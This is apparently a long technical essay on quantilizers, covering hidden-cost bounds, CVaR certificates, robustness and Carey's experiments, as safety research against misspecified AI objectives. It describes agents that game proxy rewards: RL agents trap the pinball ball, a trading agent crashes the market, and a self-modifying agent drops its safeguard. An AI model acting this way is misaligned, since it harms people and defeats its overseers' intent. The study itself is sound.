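| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.75 |
| 0.04 | 0.98 | 0.5 | 0.48 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 2 | −1.005 |

In this example, doubling the best q lowers the guarantee as much as halving it does, but the worst errors in each direction are not equally harmful. An agent that isn't selective enough can do no worse than imitation, which guarantees 0.48, while the guarantee of an agent that is too selective has no lower limit. It drops below 0.48 when q is less than 0.04 and soon becomes negative as q shrinks further.

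A wrong estimate of k leads to the same kind of mistake. If people believe k is 0.02 when it is really 0.08, they choose q = 0.2 and their true guarantee is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. With the right k, they would have chosen q = 0.4 and had a guarantee of 0.6.

When U is normally distributed, a very selective quantilizer is best only if the budget k is very small. The best q is 0.1 when k is about 0.047 standard deviations of U, 0.01 when k is about 0.0034, and 0.001 when k is about 0.00028. So a 0.01-quantilizer is the right choice only if people are confident that the average human action has a hidden cost of about one three-hundredth of a standard deviation.

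### When imitation has the better guarantee

As k grows, the best slice widens until it includes all of P. This happens when the lowest score is at least the imitator's guaranteed value, the mean of U minus k. Imitation therefore has the best guarantee when k is at least the difference between the mean and the minimum of U.

Imitation has the best guarantee when k is at least 0.5 if scores are uniform on [0, 1], but a k of 0.05 is enough if they are uniform between 0.7 and 0.8. With the narrower range and k = 0.02, the best quantilizer has q of about 0.63 and a guarantee of 0.737, hardly better than the imitator's 0.73. If people's actions all score the same, any positive k makes imitation strictly best, because selecting among the actions can't raise the score.

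If the budget is zero, no action that people ever take can have a hidden cost, so the agent should take the highest-scoring action in the support of P.

A third option is not to act at all. If doing nothing is worth 0 and has no hidden cost, the agent should act only when its best guaranteed value is positive. Acting half the time doesn't help, since it only halves the guarantee. In the uniform example, the agent should act if k is below 0.5. The rule never recommends imitation over both selection and inaction here, because imitation becomes the best way to act only when its guarantee has fallen to zero.

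Carey's pinball experiment loosely fits the rule. The hidden cost there is never negative, so Taylor's guarantee applies. Carey trained quantilizers and an imitator on 380 recorded human games. Lowering q produced no clear trend in the game score, and the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator but better than a reinforcement learning agent trained on the score alone. The agents only approximated the distributions they were meant to sample from, so the result is weak evidence about the theory. But the theory also favours imitation when selecting harder doesn't raise U.

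### A bonus for likely actions

A simpler way to combine a score with human behaviour is to add a bonus for likely actions and maximize U(a) + λ × log P(a), where λ sets the strength of the bonus. This steers the agent away from bizarre actions, but the agent still takes the action with the highest total every time. The density ratio for that action is therefore 1/P(a), and its worst-case hidden cost is k/P(a).

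Suppose people choose among ten common actions, each with probability 0.09 and a score of 0.5, and a hundred rarer ones, each with probability 0.001 and a score of 0.9. With λ = 0.05, the agent always takes the same rare action, and its worst hidden cost is 1,000k. With λ = 0.1, it always takes the same common action, which lowers the worst cost to about 11k but also lowers the score to 0.5. A 0.1-quantilizer chooses evenly among all hundred rare actions, so it scores 0.9 with a worst cost of 10k. That is the same score as the agent with λ = 0.05 at a hundredth of the worst cost, and it is better than the agent with λ = 0.1 on both measures.

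The problem gets worse as the list of actions gets finer. If each rare action is split into a thousand slightly different versions, each version has a thousandth of the probability, so an agent that always picks the same version has a worst cost a thousand times higher, while the quantilizer's worst cost doesn't change. Carey notes that in a continuum every single action has probability zero, so an agent that picks one action has no guarantee, whatever the weight on imitation. Carey found that published methods combining imitation with reinforcement learning were all variations on such a weighted sum, though their designers weren't trying to protect against errors in the reward.

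### Is the adversary too strong?

The comparison with finely divided actions may seem unfair to the agent with the bonus, because the adversary in Taylor's game can put its whole budget on one of a thousand nearly identical versions of an action. In practice, the hidden costs of such similar actions are probably nearly identical too.

Gillen defends the pessimism of the 1/q bound. The bound is usually loose, but an agent that selects harder for a high score also selects harder for errors that inflate the score, so he expects the real cost to approach the bound as q falls. If costs have a maximum, this trend must eventually stop, because the bound rises past that maximum.

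Another reply is to restrict the adversary to cost functions that a machine learning system could learn. This is also more practical, because engineers cannot train an agent against every conceivable cost function, but they could train an agent and a model of the cost against each other.

*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), by Abbeel and Ng, already works much like this. As *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes it, a classifier learns to tell a human expert's strategy from every strategy the learning agent has found so far. The agent then searches for a new strategy that the classifier mistakes for the expert's, and the cycle repeats. Abbeel and Ng call the classifier a reward function but stress that it need not match the real reward. The classifier acts as the adversary, limited to the differences it can detect.

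Suppose 1,000 equally likely actions are divided into 20 groups of 50, and the adversary must give every action in a group the same cost. The worst hidden cost is then k times the largest ratio of the agent's probability for a group to the group's original probability. An agent that always takes the best action raises its group's probability from 0.05 to 1, so its worst cost is 20k instead of 1,000k. A single action can therefore have a reasonable guarantee, which makes the case for randomizing much weaker.

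Restricting the adversary in this way means the guarantee no longer covers a harm confined to one action in a group. Suppose an order for exactly 65,536 shares triggers a fault in an exchange's software and records a false profit. Orders for 65,535 and 65,537 shares are harmless, and a model based on the orders' general features would treat all three alike. An agent that searches hard for a high score is likely to find the faulty one. The restriction is reasonable when harmful actions share recognizable features, but it removes protection against isolated errors in the score like this one.

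Learned models can also help check the unrestricted cap, without any model of the cost. A judge sees a stream of actions, half from the agent and half from P, and can bet that a given action came from the agent. It wins 1 if right and loses 1/q if wrong. If it bets whenever the action is in a set S, its average gain per action shown is (Q(S) − P(S)/q)/2. This is never positive if the agent respects the cap, and is positive for some S otherwise. If a trained judge can't achieve a positive average gain, that is evidence that the cap holds, although a better judge might still find a violation.

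### Should the agent skip the very top?

In Taylor's game, a hidden cost c(a) uses up P(a) × c(a) of the adversary's budget, whether the action scores high or low. But people often know more about where errors are likely. For example, they may have reliable estimates for familiar actions and very rough estimates for the highest-scoring ones.

Gillen builds this into the game by giving the agent a probability distribution over each policy's value instead of a single score. The distribution is narrow where the evidence is good and wide where it is poor. People also have a generalization bound, an upper limit on the model's average loss on new examples of normal behaviour. The loss is high when the model considered a policy's true value unlikely. The adversary may choose any true values that keep the average loss within a limit, and by the 1/q argument that limit loosens as the agent becomes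 more selective. Pushing a policy's true value far below the estimate adds more loss when the distribution is narrow than when it is wide.

In Gillen's numerical solution of a toy problem, the best agent was sometimes exactly a quantilizer. At other times it also left out the upper end of the slice, because the estimates there were too noisy. When the known constraint is a limit on the average distance between the proxy and the true value, as in Taylor's version, Gillen finds that the best agent is always a quantilizer.

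A simpler case shows the reason for the cut. Suppose the best 1 per cent of actions have an estimated value of 1.0 that could be wrong by 0.6, and the next 10 per cent have an estimated value of 0.8 that could be wrong by 0.1. The first group might be worth only 0.4, but the second is worth at least 0.7. An agent that wants the highest guaranteed value should rank the second group higher.

The evidence for the cut is weak. Gillen made up the generalization bound in his toy problem, setting it at more than ten times the actual average loss, and describes part of his optimization method as hacky. Bounds of this kind are also often loose in practice, and the looser the bound, the less selective the agent can be. One that he cites allows an error rate of about 16 per cent for a handwritten-digit classifier whose true rate is about 1.8 per cent.

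The cap on density ratios also seems to hold after the change. If the best agent gave some of its better policies less probability than the largest ratio allows, it could move probability to them from the worst policies it uses. This would raise its guaranteed value without raising the largest ratio. The argument is only heuristic, because the adversary's reply changes whenever the agent's distribution does. But it suggests that the agent still samples from a region of P with the probabilities scaled up by a constant, and that noisy estimates change only which actions belong in the region. In the two-group example, an agent with q = 0.1 would sample evenly from the second group and never choose from the top 1 per cent.

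## In what sense is a quantilizer distributionally robust?

A decision is distributionally robust if its guarantee holds for every probability distribution in a stated set. Kuhn and colleagues trace the idea to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied a newsvendor deciding how much stock to order while knowing only the mean and variance of demand. An imaginary opponent, called nature, then chooses the most damaging demand distribution with that mean and variance, and the vendor looks for the order that does best in that worst case. Later work often uses the set of distributions close to a reference distribution instead, and the bounded-ratio set is an example.

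A quantilizer can be either player in such a game. When the cost is hidden, the quantilizer is the decision-maker and nature chooses the cost. When people decide how to protect themselves from whatever the quantilizer might select, they are the decision-makers and the quantilizer takes nature's role.

### One payoff, two games

In the worst-case form of CVaR, every action already has its cost, and an adversary chooses a distribution Q from the bounded-ratio set. In Taylor's game the agent chooses Q and the adversary chooses the costs. The payoff is the same in both games. If r(a) is the density ratio Q(a)/P(a), then

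E_Q[c] = Σ P(a) × r(a) × c(a)

CVaR fixes c and lets r vary up to 1/q, while Taylor's game fixes r and lets c vary within the budget. Suppose four actions, A to D, are equally likely under P, with q = 0.5 and k = 1. The table gives the expected hidden cost of three agents under four cost functions, each with mean 1 under P.

| Agent | Cost of 4 on A | Cost of 4 on C | Cost of 2 on A and B | Cost of 1 on every action |
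|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plays A or B | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Plays C or D | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Imitates P | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The largest number in each column is the CVaR of that cost at level 0.5. The largest number in each row is that agent's worst hidden cost, which equals k times its largest density ratio. No entry exceeds k/q = 2, because the ratios never exceed 2 and the costs average 1. This inequality gives both guarantees because it holds whether an adversary chooses the ratios or the costs.

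In Taylor's game the adversary moves second, but this gives it no advantage. When the agent moves first, it can guarantee t, the threshold of the best slice. It could do no better if the adversary moved first, because the cost function described in the previous section holds every agent to at most t. *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes and their Connection to Risk Measures* (2020) gives the condition for exchanging the order of moves when actions are random. Taylor's game meets this condition because the adversary sees the distribution over actions but not the action drawn.

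A betting problem shows why that condition matters. Kuhn and colleagues link distributional robustness to ambiguity aversion, a preference for known odds over unknown ones, which Daniel Ellsberg made famous in 1961. Many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls than on one with an unknown mix. But a bettor who chooses a colour by flipping a fair coin wins half the time whatever the mix, as long as nobody fills the urn after seeing the coin. The quantilizer's random draw protects it from unknown costs in the same way.

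### A certificate for any goal

The CVaR of a hidden cost is the maximum expected cost over the whole bounded-ratio set, so it bounds the expected cost of every process that selects actions under the same cap, whatever proxy utility that process uses. In the running example, with 1,000 actions and q = 0.01, the bound is 71 whether the agent ranks actions by profit or at random. It holds even if someone tampers with the score so that the most costly actions rank highest. The agent would then sample from the ten most costly actions, for an expected cost of exactly 71. It would cause the crash one time in ten, whereas a maximizer with the same score would cause it every time.

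The certificate applies to any process that never makes an action more than 100 times as likely as P does, whether that process is a quantilizer, a committee, or a program that changes its goal every morning. It depends on P, q and the cost, not on the agent's goals, so people could compute it before anyone has written a proxy utility, and it would remain valid after they revised the proxy. To confirm that it applies, an inspector has to check the cap, perhaps with the betting test from the previous section, but doesn't have to find out the agent's goals.

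People can also use the certificate to choose between safeguards, where the quantilizer plays nature's role of picking the distribution. Suppose a trading firm can afford one of two measures. Closer supervision would eliminate the 45 small harms and lower the mean cost under P from 0.79 to 0.70. A circuit breaker would cut the cost of the crash from 500 to 420 and lower the mean to 0.71. Supervision is therefore slightly better for human traders. For a capped agent with an unknown goal, the circuit breaker is better, because it leaves a worst-case expected cost of (420 + 200 + 10)/10 = 63, compared with 700/10 = 70 under supervision. The 1/q bound would still favour supervision, at 70 compared with 71 for the circuit breaker, because it depends only on the mean.

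With many possible safeguards, the firm would need a computer to compare them. *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010), a review of the field, gives the same set for CVaR. Because the set has flat faces, finding the decision with the best worst case over the set is a linear program when the original problem is linear, and standard software can solve it.

The set here represents what an agent might select, whereas in most applications it represents uncertainty about which distribution is the true one. Kuhn and colleagues describe sets around a distribution built from past data, which can shrink to that single distribution as more data come in. Perfect knowledge of P wouldn't shrink the quantilizer's set. People can shrink it only by building a less selective agent.

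The certificate bounds the expected cost but does not guarantee any benefit. An agent that seeks out harm satisfies the bound, so the bound is reassuring only if people could accept an expected cost of 71.

### Average cost is not risk

CVaR is used to guard against worst cases, but its connection to quantilizers does not by itself show that a quantilizer is cautious. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Rigter's 2022 doctoral thesis, separates two kinds of caution. A robust method prepares for the worst of several plausible models of the world, regardless of how likely each one is. A risk-sensitive method takes the probabilities as known and evaluates the whole distribution of possible outcomes, usually to avoid bad ones.

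A quantilizer isn't cautious about the spread of an action's outcomes. One of Rigter's examples is an aggressive medical treatment that works best for most patients and harms a few. Suppose it is worth 100 to nine patients in ten and nothing to the rest, an average of 90, while a gentler treatment is worth 85 to everyone. A quantilizer that orders actions by expected proxy utility ranks the aggressive treatment higher. An agent that maximizes the average over the worst tenth of cases would prefer the gentle one, because that average is 85 for the gentle treatment and 0 for the aggressive one.

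The guarantee on hidden cost is also about an average. When a single action carries a cost of 1,000, as in an earlier example, an expected cost of 100 means a one in ten chance of losing 1,000. A firm that could absorb a loss of 100 might not survive a loss of 1,000.

Applying the density-ratio cap twice bounds the tail of the quantilizer's own costs. The mean cost over the worst fraction b of its draws is the expected cost under a distribution whose density is at most 1/b times the quantilizer's. The quantilizer's density is at most 1/q times that of P, so this distribution's density is at most 1/(qb) times that of P. The worst tenth of a 0.01-quantilizer's draws therefore has a mean cost of at most the CVaR of c under P at level 0.001. In the running example this bound is 500, the cost of the crash, and the quantilizer reaches this bound whenever the crash is in its slice.

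Making the agent risk-averse in its proxy utility would not replace the cap. In a reply to a reader on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, one of the writers compares quantilizers with a proposal for AI systems that value each extra unit of reward less than the one before. The writer calls the two ideas similar in spirit but notes that such an AI can still be an expected utility maximizer. In the trading example from the start, both profits are certain, so even a very risk-averse agent takes the extra 0.1 and brings the market down.

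### When the world model may be wrong too

An action can have several outcomes, and c(a) is the average harm over all of them. The bounded-ratio set changes how often the agent takes each action but leaves the probabilities of its outcomes alone. Let W(w|a) be the modelled probability of outcome w after action a, and suppose the real probability could be up to 1/b times as high. For each pair of an action and an outcome, the real probability is then at most

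P(a)/q × W(w|a)/b

The joint density ratio never exceeds 1/(qb), so the expected hidden cost is at most k/(qb). With q = 0.01 and b = 0.1, this bound is 1,000k, compared with 100k for k/q.

The expected cost can grow by the full factor. Suppose one action in a thousand has a 1 per cent chance of causing harm of 100,000, and the other actions are harmless, so k = 1. The agent can raise the action's probability to 1/10, and model error can raise the chance of harm to 1/10, which makes the expected cost 0.1 × 0.1 × 100,000 = 1,000.

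In other cases the joint cap is far too pessimistic. Suppose every action has the same 1 per cent chance of causing harm of 100, so that k is again 1. The agent's choice of action then makes no difference, and the error can raise the chance of harm to at most 10 per cent, for an expected cost of 10. But the CVaR over pairs of actions and outcomes at level 0.001 is 100, because the worst thousandth of cases all involve harm, and k/(qb) is 1,000. To get the exact figure, we work out the worst-case cost of each action when its own outcomes shift, then take the CVaR of those costs at level q.

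Nature may see the agent's action before shifting the outcomes, as in the sequential problems of *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes and their Connection to Risk Measures*. The joint cap allows this because the limit of 1/b holds separately after each action. But the cost adversary must allocate its budget k before the quantilizer draws an action.

A firm may not need the extra factor if it estimates k from records of the harm that human trades caused, because errors in its market model don't affect that estimate. The factor is useful when k comes from a simulation, or when conditions may change after the records end. For example, a thin market might make an ordinary order ten times as likely to set off a crash. The factor never covers an outcome to which the model assigns zero probability, since any multiple of zero is zero.

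Allowing for errors in the model also reduces performance. Keeping the total factor at 100 with b = 0.1 requires raising q from 0.01 to 0.1. If scores are normally distributed, this lowers the expected gain over human performance from 2.67 standard deviations to 1.75.

### Infrafunctions

Distributions and costs also exchange roles in infra-Bayesianism, a decision theory in which an agent's beliefs are a set of probability distributions and the agent plans for the worst one. In *Infrafunctions and robust optimization*, a LessWrong post by Diffractor, the agent instead has a set of utility functions and judges each distribution over actions by the function in the set that gives it the lowest expected value. The post calls a set of utility functions used this way an infrafunction.

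Diffractor wants to explain why an intelligent agent would keep choosing at random. With a single utility function, a random mixture of actions is optimal only if every action in it is optimal. An agent that samples from a slice but judges itself by U alone would therefore gain by rewriting itself to always take the best action. With a set of utility functions, a mixture can have a better worst case than any single action in it, as the coin flip does with the urn, so the incentive to rewrite itself can disappear.

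According to the post, a quantilizer is optimal for an agent that considers every utility function V with

E_P[|U − V|] ≤ ε

and plans for the worst of them. Such an agent believes that its score is a corrupted version of the true one and that the error is small on average under P. It believes nothing else about the error. The post credits the result to Taylor and to Vanessa Kosoy, who also works on infra-Bayesianism.

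This set is larger than the one in Taylor's game because V can exceed U for some actions, which amounts to a hidden benefit. An adversary that raised V above U would use some of its budget to help the agent, so the worst V is always U minus some hidden cost. The guarantee is therefore the same as in the cost game, with ε in place of k.

The post says that this works for some ε but doesn't work out which ε corresponds to which q. The rule for choosing q in the previous section gives that correspondence.

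The infrafunction account explains when a quantilizer is the best choice, but it depends on matching q to ε. The CVaR bound holds even without that match, so a quantilizer that is too selective for the true size of the error is a poor choice, but its expected hidden cost still can't exceed the CVaR.

Diffractor also shows how the best agent changes with the belief about the error. If the error is at most ε for every action in the support, each distribution over those actions loses at most ε, so the agent should take the highest-scoring action in the support. If the limit applies to the average squared error, the best agent gives extra probability to each action whose score exceeds a threshold, in proportion to the excess. The cap on density ratios comes specifically from a limit on the average size of the error.

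Another result in the post, the Crappy Optimizer Theorem, is close to the theory of coherent risk measures. It considers any process that chooses an action for each score function, and sets four conditions on the score the process attains. Together, these conditions are equivalent to the properties that Artzner and colleagues required of a risk measure. Any process that meets them attains exactly the same score as a maximizer restricted to a certain convex set of distributions. For a quantilizer, that set is the bounded-ratio set. Diffractor warns against reading much into the theorem, because many real optimization processes may break one of the conditions.

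One commenter on the post objects that infrafunctions hide the hard part of making a quantilizer stable. If the bound on the average error holds, an ordinary quantilizer is already safe from plans that build a harmful optimizer, because such plans must be very improbable under P. The hard part is getting a tight bound. The commenter suspects that with a simple base distribution over policies, "create an optimizer" would make up most of the top of the ranking. The objection seems right about hidden cost, which depends on ε and the density ratios under either account. But it doesn't settle whether an agent that can rewrite itself would keep the random draw, which the infrafunction account does address.

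### Does the word "robust" mislead?

Machine learning researchers often use "robust" to mean that a model withstands small changes to its input. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) study classifiers that give wrong answers after imperceptible changes. The usual remedy is to train on the worst such changes, but they propose protecting against most changes instead of all. A quantilizer has no built-in protection against small input changes. If one scrambles the proxy utility, the slice fills with different actions, and the agent may become useless. Its limit on hidden cost still holds, because that limit applies to any ranking of the actions.

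"Robust" is also an odd word for how a quantilizer treats its own score, U. A robust decision-maker plans for the worst distribution in a set, whereas a quantilizer samples from the one that is best according to U. Kuhn and colleagues call the best-case version of a robust problem its optimistic counterpart, and link it to algorithms that try an uncertain option because it might turn out well. But an optimist hopes that the favourable distribution is the true one, while a quantilizer can make it the true one by sampling from it.

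Robust optimization has long included uncertainty about the objective. *Equilibrium Computation and Robust Optimization in Zero Sum Games with Submodular Structure* (2017) describes a decision-maker who knows only that the true objective lies in some set. The decision-maker chooses a distribution over actions, and nature chooses the objective. Taylor's game has this form, so calling a quantilizer robust is ordinary usage in that field.

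Uncertainty about the objective is also the kind quantilizers are meant to handle. Suppose engineers made the trading agent robust to every plausible state of the market but left crashes out of its score. The agent would still crash the market for an extra 0.1, and more reliably than before. Robustness to unfamiliar markets is valuable once the score is right, but it can't make up for a cost the score leaves out.

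Calling a quantilizer "robust" is therefore defensible if people say what it is robust to, which is hidden costs in its score, on average and within a budget. Without that qualification, a firm might think its agent is safe against a single ruinous loss or a change in the market. With q = 0.01 and b = 0.1, either of these can multiply the relevant limit by another factor of ten. "Distributionally robust" fits the CVaR certificate better than the agent, because the certificate is the guarantee that holds for every distribution in the set.

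## What happens when hidden effects can be good as well as bad?

A score can leave out benefits as well as harms. When the trading agent buys shares from a pension fund that needs cash that day, the fund benefits in a way that the agent's profit doesn't measure, so the hidden cost of the trade is negative. The 1/q bound assumes that no trade has a negative hidden cost.

Suppose every action in the running example, with 1,000 actions and q = 0.01, also brings people a benefit of 1 that the score omits. Each hidden cost falls by 1, so the average under P falls from 0.79 to −0.21. Dividing by q gives −21, which is not a valid upper bound on the quantilizer's average hidden cost, because it would require an average hidden benefit of at least 21 when no action has a hidden benefit of more than 1.

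The bound fails because the cap on density ratios limits how much more likely the agent can make a harmful action, but not how much less likely it can make a beneficial one. Under P, benefits offset some of the harm, but a quantilizer can make the harmful actions 100 times as likely and drop the beneficial ones altogether.

### Adding a constant to the cost

Suppose an action can be better than its score by at most b, so that c(a) is never below −b. Adding b to every hidden cost makes all of them zero or positive and raises the budget from k to k + b. The 1/q bound then applies, and subtracting b again gives

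E_Q[c] ≤ (k + b)/q − b = k/q + b(1 − q)/q

With k = 0.1, b = 1 and q = 0.1, the bound is 1.1/0.1 − 1 = 10. The term k/q contributes 1, and the term with b contributes the other 9. At q = 1 the term with b is zero, because the quantilizer imitates the base distribution and every benefit stays as frequent as it was.

Carey proves this bound and shows that an adversary can reach it by giving one action in the slice a large cost and every other action a benefit of b. With 1,000 equally likely actions and the same k, b and q, the single cost can be 1,099, because the benefits of the other 999 actions offset most of it under P. The quantilizer takes the costly action one time in a hundred, which adds 10.99 to its expected cost. The benefits of the other actions subtract 0.99, leaving a net expected cost of 10.

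Raising every score by the same amount doesn't help. If people add 1 point to every action's U, the score no longer understates any action's value, so the costs are all zero or positive. But the ranking is the same, so the agent behaves exactly as before, and the average overstatement has risen from 0.1 to 1.1.

The CVaR bound needs no such repair, because its proof uses only the cap on the ratios. If every action gains a benefit of 1, the CVaR in the running example falls by the same amount, from 71 to 70.

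Suppose instead that only 790 of the 950 harmless actions bring a benefit of 1. The mean hidden cost is then zero, and so is k/q, but the ten worst actions haven't changed, so the CVaR is still 71. Rockafellar and Uryasev's threshold formula gives two upper bounds on the CVaR. A threshold of −1 gives the bound with b, which is 99. A threshold of 0 gives the average harm, counting benefits as zero, divided by q, which is 79.

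If people count each benefit as zero when they average hidden costs to get k, k/q remains a valid limit and they don't need to know b. The audit of ordinary trades described earlier does this, because it counts only the trades whose profit overstates their full value. If a firm let good trades offset bad ones, it would report an average hidden cost of zero, but its agent could still have an expected cost of 71.

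### Which agent has the best guarantee?

Carey extends Taylor's game to hidden effects that can be good as well as bad, and calls the general form a robust reward problem. The hidden cost must still average at most k under P, but benefits now offset harms in that average. Which agent has the best guarantee then depends on how good or bad a hidden effect can be.

| Limits on hidden effects | Agent with the best guarantee | Guaranteed value |
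|---|---|---|
| Benefits at most b, harms unlimited | Quantilizer | E_Q[U] − (k + b)/q + b |
| Harms at most M, benefits unlimited | Maximizer or imitator | The larger of (highest U) − M and E_P[U] − k |
| Unlimited in both directions | Imitator | E_P[U] − k |

When only benefits have a limit, the earlier rule for choosing q still works, with k + b in place of k. Suppose again that U is uniform on [0, 1] and k = 0.02. Without hidden benefits, the best q is 0.2 and the guarantee is 0.8. If b is 0.1, the best q rises to about 0.49 and the guarantee falls to 0.61. Once b reaches 0.48, the best q is 1, so the agent should imitate. Allowing for modest hidden benefits therefore removes most of the reason to use a small q.

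When hidden harms are limited but hidden benefits are not, the adversary can put a cost of M on every action in the slice and enough benefit outside it to keep the average within the budget. The cap then doesn't help the agent. With M = 0.3, the maximizer guarantees 0.7, the 0.2-quantilizer 0.6 and the imitator 0.48. With M = 0.8, they guarantee 0.2, 0.1 and 0.48. The quantilizer never has the best guarantee of the three, whatever the value of M.

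Carey's proof covers every other agent by splitting its distribution into a part that copies P and a remainder. The adversary puts the full harm on the remainder, so the agent's value is at most a weighted average of the imitator's guarantee and the maximizer's, and can't exceed the larger of the two. This result is enough for Carey's conclusion. The paper's theorem is stronger, that no agent can beat either one, and can't be right because the maximizer beats the imitator in the example with M = 0.3.

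Few real tasks limit hidden harm but not hidden benefit. If harm is at most M and benefit at most b, the quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most the smaller of M and (k + b)/q − b, and quantilizing can be worthwhile again. In the uniform example with b = 0.1, the best quantilizer guarantees 0.61, which is better than the maximizer's guarantee when M is above 0.39.

If hidden harms and benefits can both be arbitrarily large, any departure from imitation loses the guarantee. Both distributions sum to 1, so if the agent's differs from P, it makes at least one action more likely than P does and another less likely. The adversary can assign a harm to the more likely action and a benefit to the less likely one, sized so that they cancel in expectation under P. Under the agent's distribution, they leave an expected net harm, which the adversary can make as large as it likes by scaling up both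 effects.

Even a very mild quantilizer can have a large expected cost when hidden benefits offset hidden harms under P. With 1,000 equally likely actions and q = 0.99, the agent drops only the ten lowest-scoring ones. Suppose one action it keeps has a harm of a billion and one it drops has a benefit of a billion. The average cost under P is zero, but the agent takes the harmful action with probability 1/990, for an expected cost of about 1.01 million. The CVaR at level 0.99 equals this expected cost, so the CVaR bound still holds. But a budget of zero for the average net cost under P doesn't limit how large that CVaR can be.

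### Butterfly effects

An ordinary action can have enormous consequences decades later. For example, a trade might bring forward a company's collapse, so that thousands of people end up in different jobs. Taylor worried that most ordinary actions might be either very good or very bad in the long run, with the two nearly cancelling on average. A quantilizer might then keep most of the harm and lose the benefits that offset it.

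Suppose half of all ordinary actions eventually do good worth X and the other half do harm worth X. An imitator's long-run effect averages zero, but a quantilizer with q between 0.5 and 1 could have an expected cost of up to (1 − q)X/q, which is X/9 at q = 0.9. The 1/q bound therefore fails, since 1/q times zero is zero. Counting only the harms makes the bound hold, but if X is enormous the bound is too large to be useful, because the imitator's average harm is already X/2.

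The expected cost gets this high only if the score ranks the harmful actions above the beneficial ones. If U carries no information about the distant future, long-run effects average zero for the quantilizer too. Taylor's worry is more serious for a superintelligent agent that could predict which actions will turn out well, because its score might then reflect those predictions. But a high score might accompany good long-run effects as easily as bad ones.

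The worry therefore seems weak for an agent whose score and forecasts stop at the end of the trading day, and serious for one that plans over decades. People can also leave very distant effects out of c and accept a guarantee that covers, say, only the next year. The limit b is easier to defend for that year than for all time.

### Random errors

An adversary places hidden effects where they do the most damage. Random errors that are independent of an action's true value can be much less harmful. Let V be an action's true value, and suppose its score is V plus a random error that can be positive or negative and averages zero. The hidden cost is then the error.

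*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), a paper on the limits of optimizing AI systems, describes how the outcome depends on the tails of the distributions of true value and error. It tracks the average true value of the options whose scores are in the top fraction, which is what a quantilizer obtains. If extreme true values are more common than extreme errors, selecting harder still helps. As extreme errors become more common, selecting harder first stops helping and then lowers the average.

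Two made-up cases illustrate the difference. In both, V is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. In the first, the error is also normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. In the second, 998 actions in 1,000 have no error, one has an error of +10 and one has an error of −10. The table shows how much the quantilizer's average true value exceeds the human average.

| q | Normal errors | Rare large errors |
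|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| 0.01 | 1.88 | 2.43 |
| 0.001 | 2.38 | 0 |

With normal errors, half of the gain in score is false at every q, but the other half is real and keeps growing as q shrinks. With rare large errors, the agent does better at first, because nearly all scores are accurate. But at q = 0.001 the slice contains only actions with an error of +10, and these are no better than average.

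In the second case, the harms alone average 0.01 under P, which limits the expected hidden cost to 0.01/q, or 10 at q = 0.001. The quantilizer's actual expected cost is also 10, so the worst case can happen without an adversary when a few errors are much larger than any real differences between actions.

### Carey's experiments

Carey tested quantilizers on three games in which the agents' proxy differed from the true goal. In Mountain Car, a car has to reach a finish line as quickly as possible, and the proxy rewards it at each step for being further to the right. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot has to stay up and move forward, and the proxy is its average forward lean at the ankle. The third game is the earlier pinball task, which has a hidden penalty for trapping the ball.

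Carey ranked recorded human games by proxy score, kept the top fraction and trained a neural network to copy the players' moves in them. Carey also trained an imitator the same way on all the games, and a reinforcement learning agent on the proxy alone. Carey played the Mountain Car games, split the Hopper games with a student volunteer and took the pinball games from a public dataset. The results cover five training runs with different random seeds.

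| Game | Recorded games | Quantilizers compared with the imitator |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Somewhat worse |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Much better at q = 0.01, little different at larger q |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Somewhat worse |

All three reinforcement learning agents got high proxy scores but did badly on the true goal. The car stayed on a hill without finishing, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball. Quantilizers beat these agents in every game, but only the 0.01-quantilizer in Hopper clearly beat imitation. According to the paper's abstract, quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks", which is true of the reinforcement learning agents but not of the imitator.

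The paper is also inconsistent about which quantilizers Carey tested. The text gives values of q from 0.125 to 0.5, but the results caption lists 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, and the one clear win over imitation is at a value outside the text's range. The two players' Hopper games add up to 3,735, a hundred fewer than the stated total. These slips don't change the results, but they make it hard to tell exactly what Carey ran.

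In theory, the quantilizer has a guarantee only in Pinball. Carey classes the hidden effects in the other two games as unbounded, so only the imitator has a guarantee there. Yet the quantilizer did best in Hopper, probably because people who leaned further forward also tended to play better, so ranking the recorded games by lean selected good ones. Whether the proxy and the true goal agreed among the recorded games mattered more than whether the hidden effect was good or bad.

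The experiments couldn't test the size of the bound. In Hopper the hidden effect is the difference between a game score and an angle in radians, so k and b depend on an arbitrary choice of how many points a radian is worth. The slices were also small. One per cent is about 38 Hopper games and about four pinball games, too few for a network to learn the slice accurately.

### Other tests

Before Carey's experiment, *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), by Everitt and colleagues, studied agents that sometimes observe a false reward. In a small grid world, a quantilizing agent earned much more true reward than Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, although its results varied more. The quantilizing agent used a fixed reward threshold, and the paper leaves open how an agent could set its own. The rule for choosing q can be used to set the threshold when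 people know the budget k, but the grid-world agent had no value for k.

Later work has mostly used the same method for a different purpose. *Quantile Filtered Imitation Learning* (2021) applies it to learning from a fixed set of recorded decisions. In its synthetic experiment, the algorithm first learns one model of the recorded behaviour and another of each action's reward. For each situation, it then draws 100 actions from the behaviour model and uses a chosen quantile of their estimated rewards as the cut-off for the actions it imitates.

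The evaluation uses the same reward that the second model tries to estimate, so it tests whether the method copes with estimation errors, which can go in either direction, but not whether it avoids a harm that the reward omits. Carey credits Mishra and colleagues (2017) with rediscovering the same idea in planning research. In their version, the score is the result that a learned model of the world predicts.

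Direct follow-ups are rare. In 2023 a team at AI Safety Camp set out to investigate variations of the quantilizer, but it spent most of its time on the foundations of agency and toy examples, according to *AISC team report soft optimization Bayes and Goodhart*.

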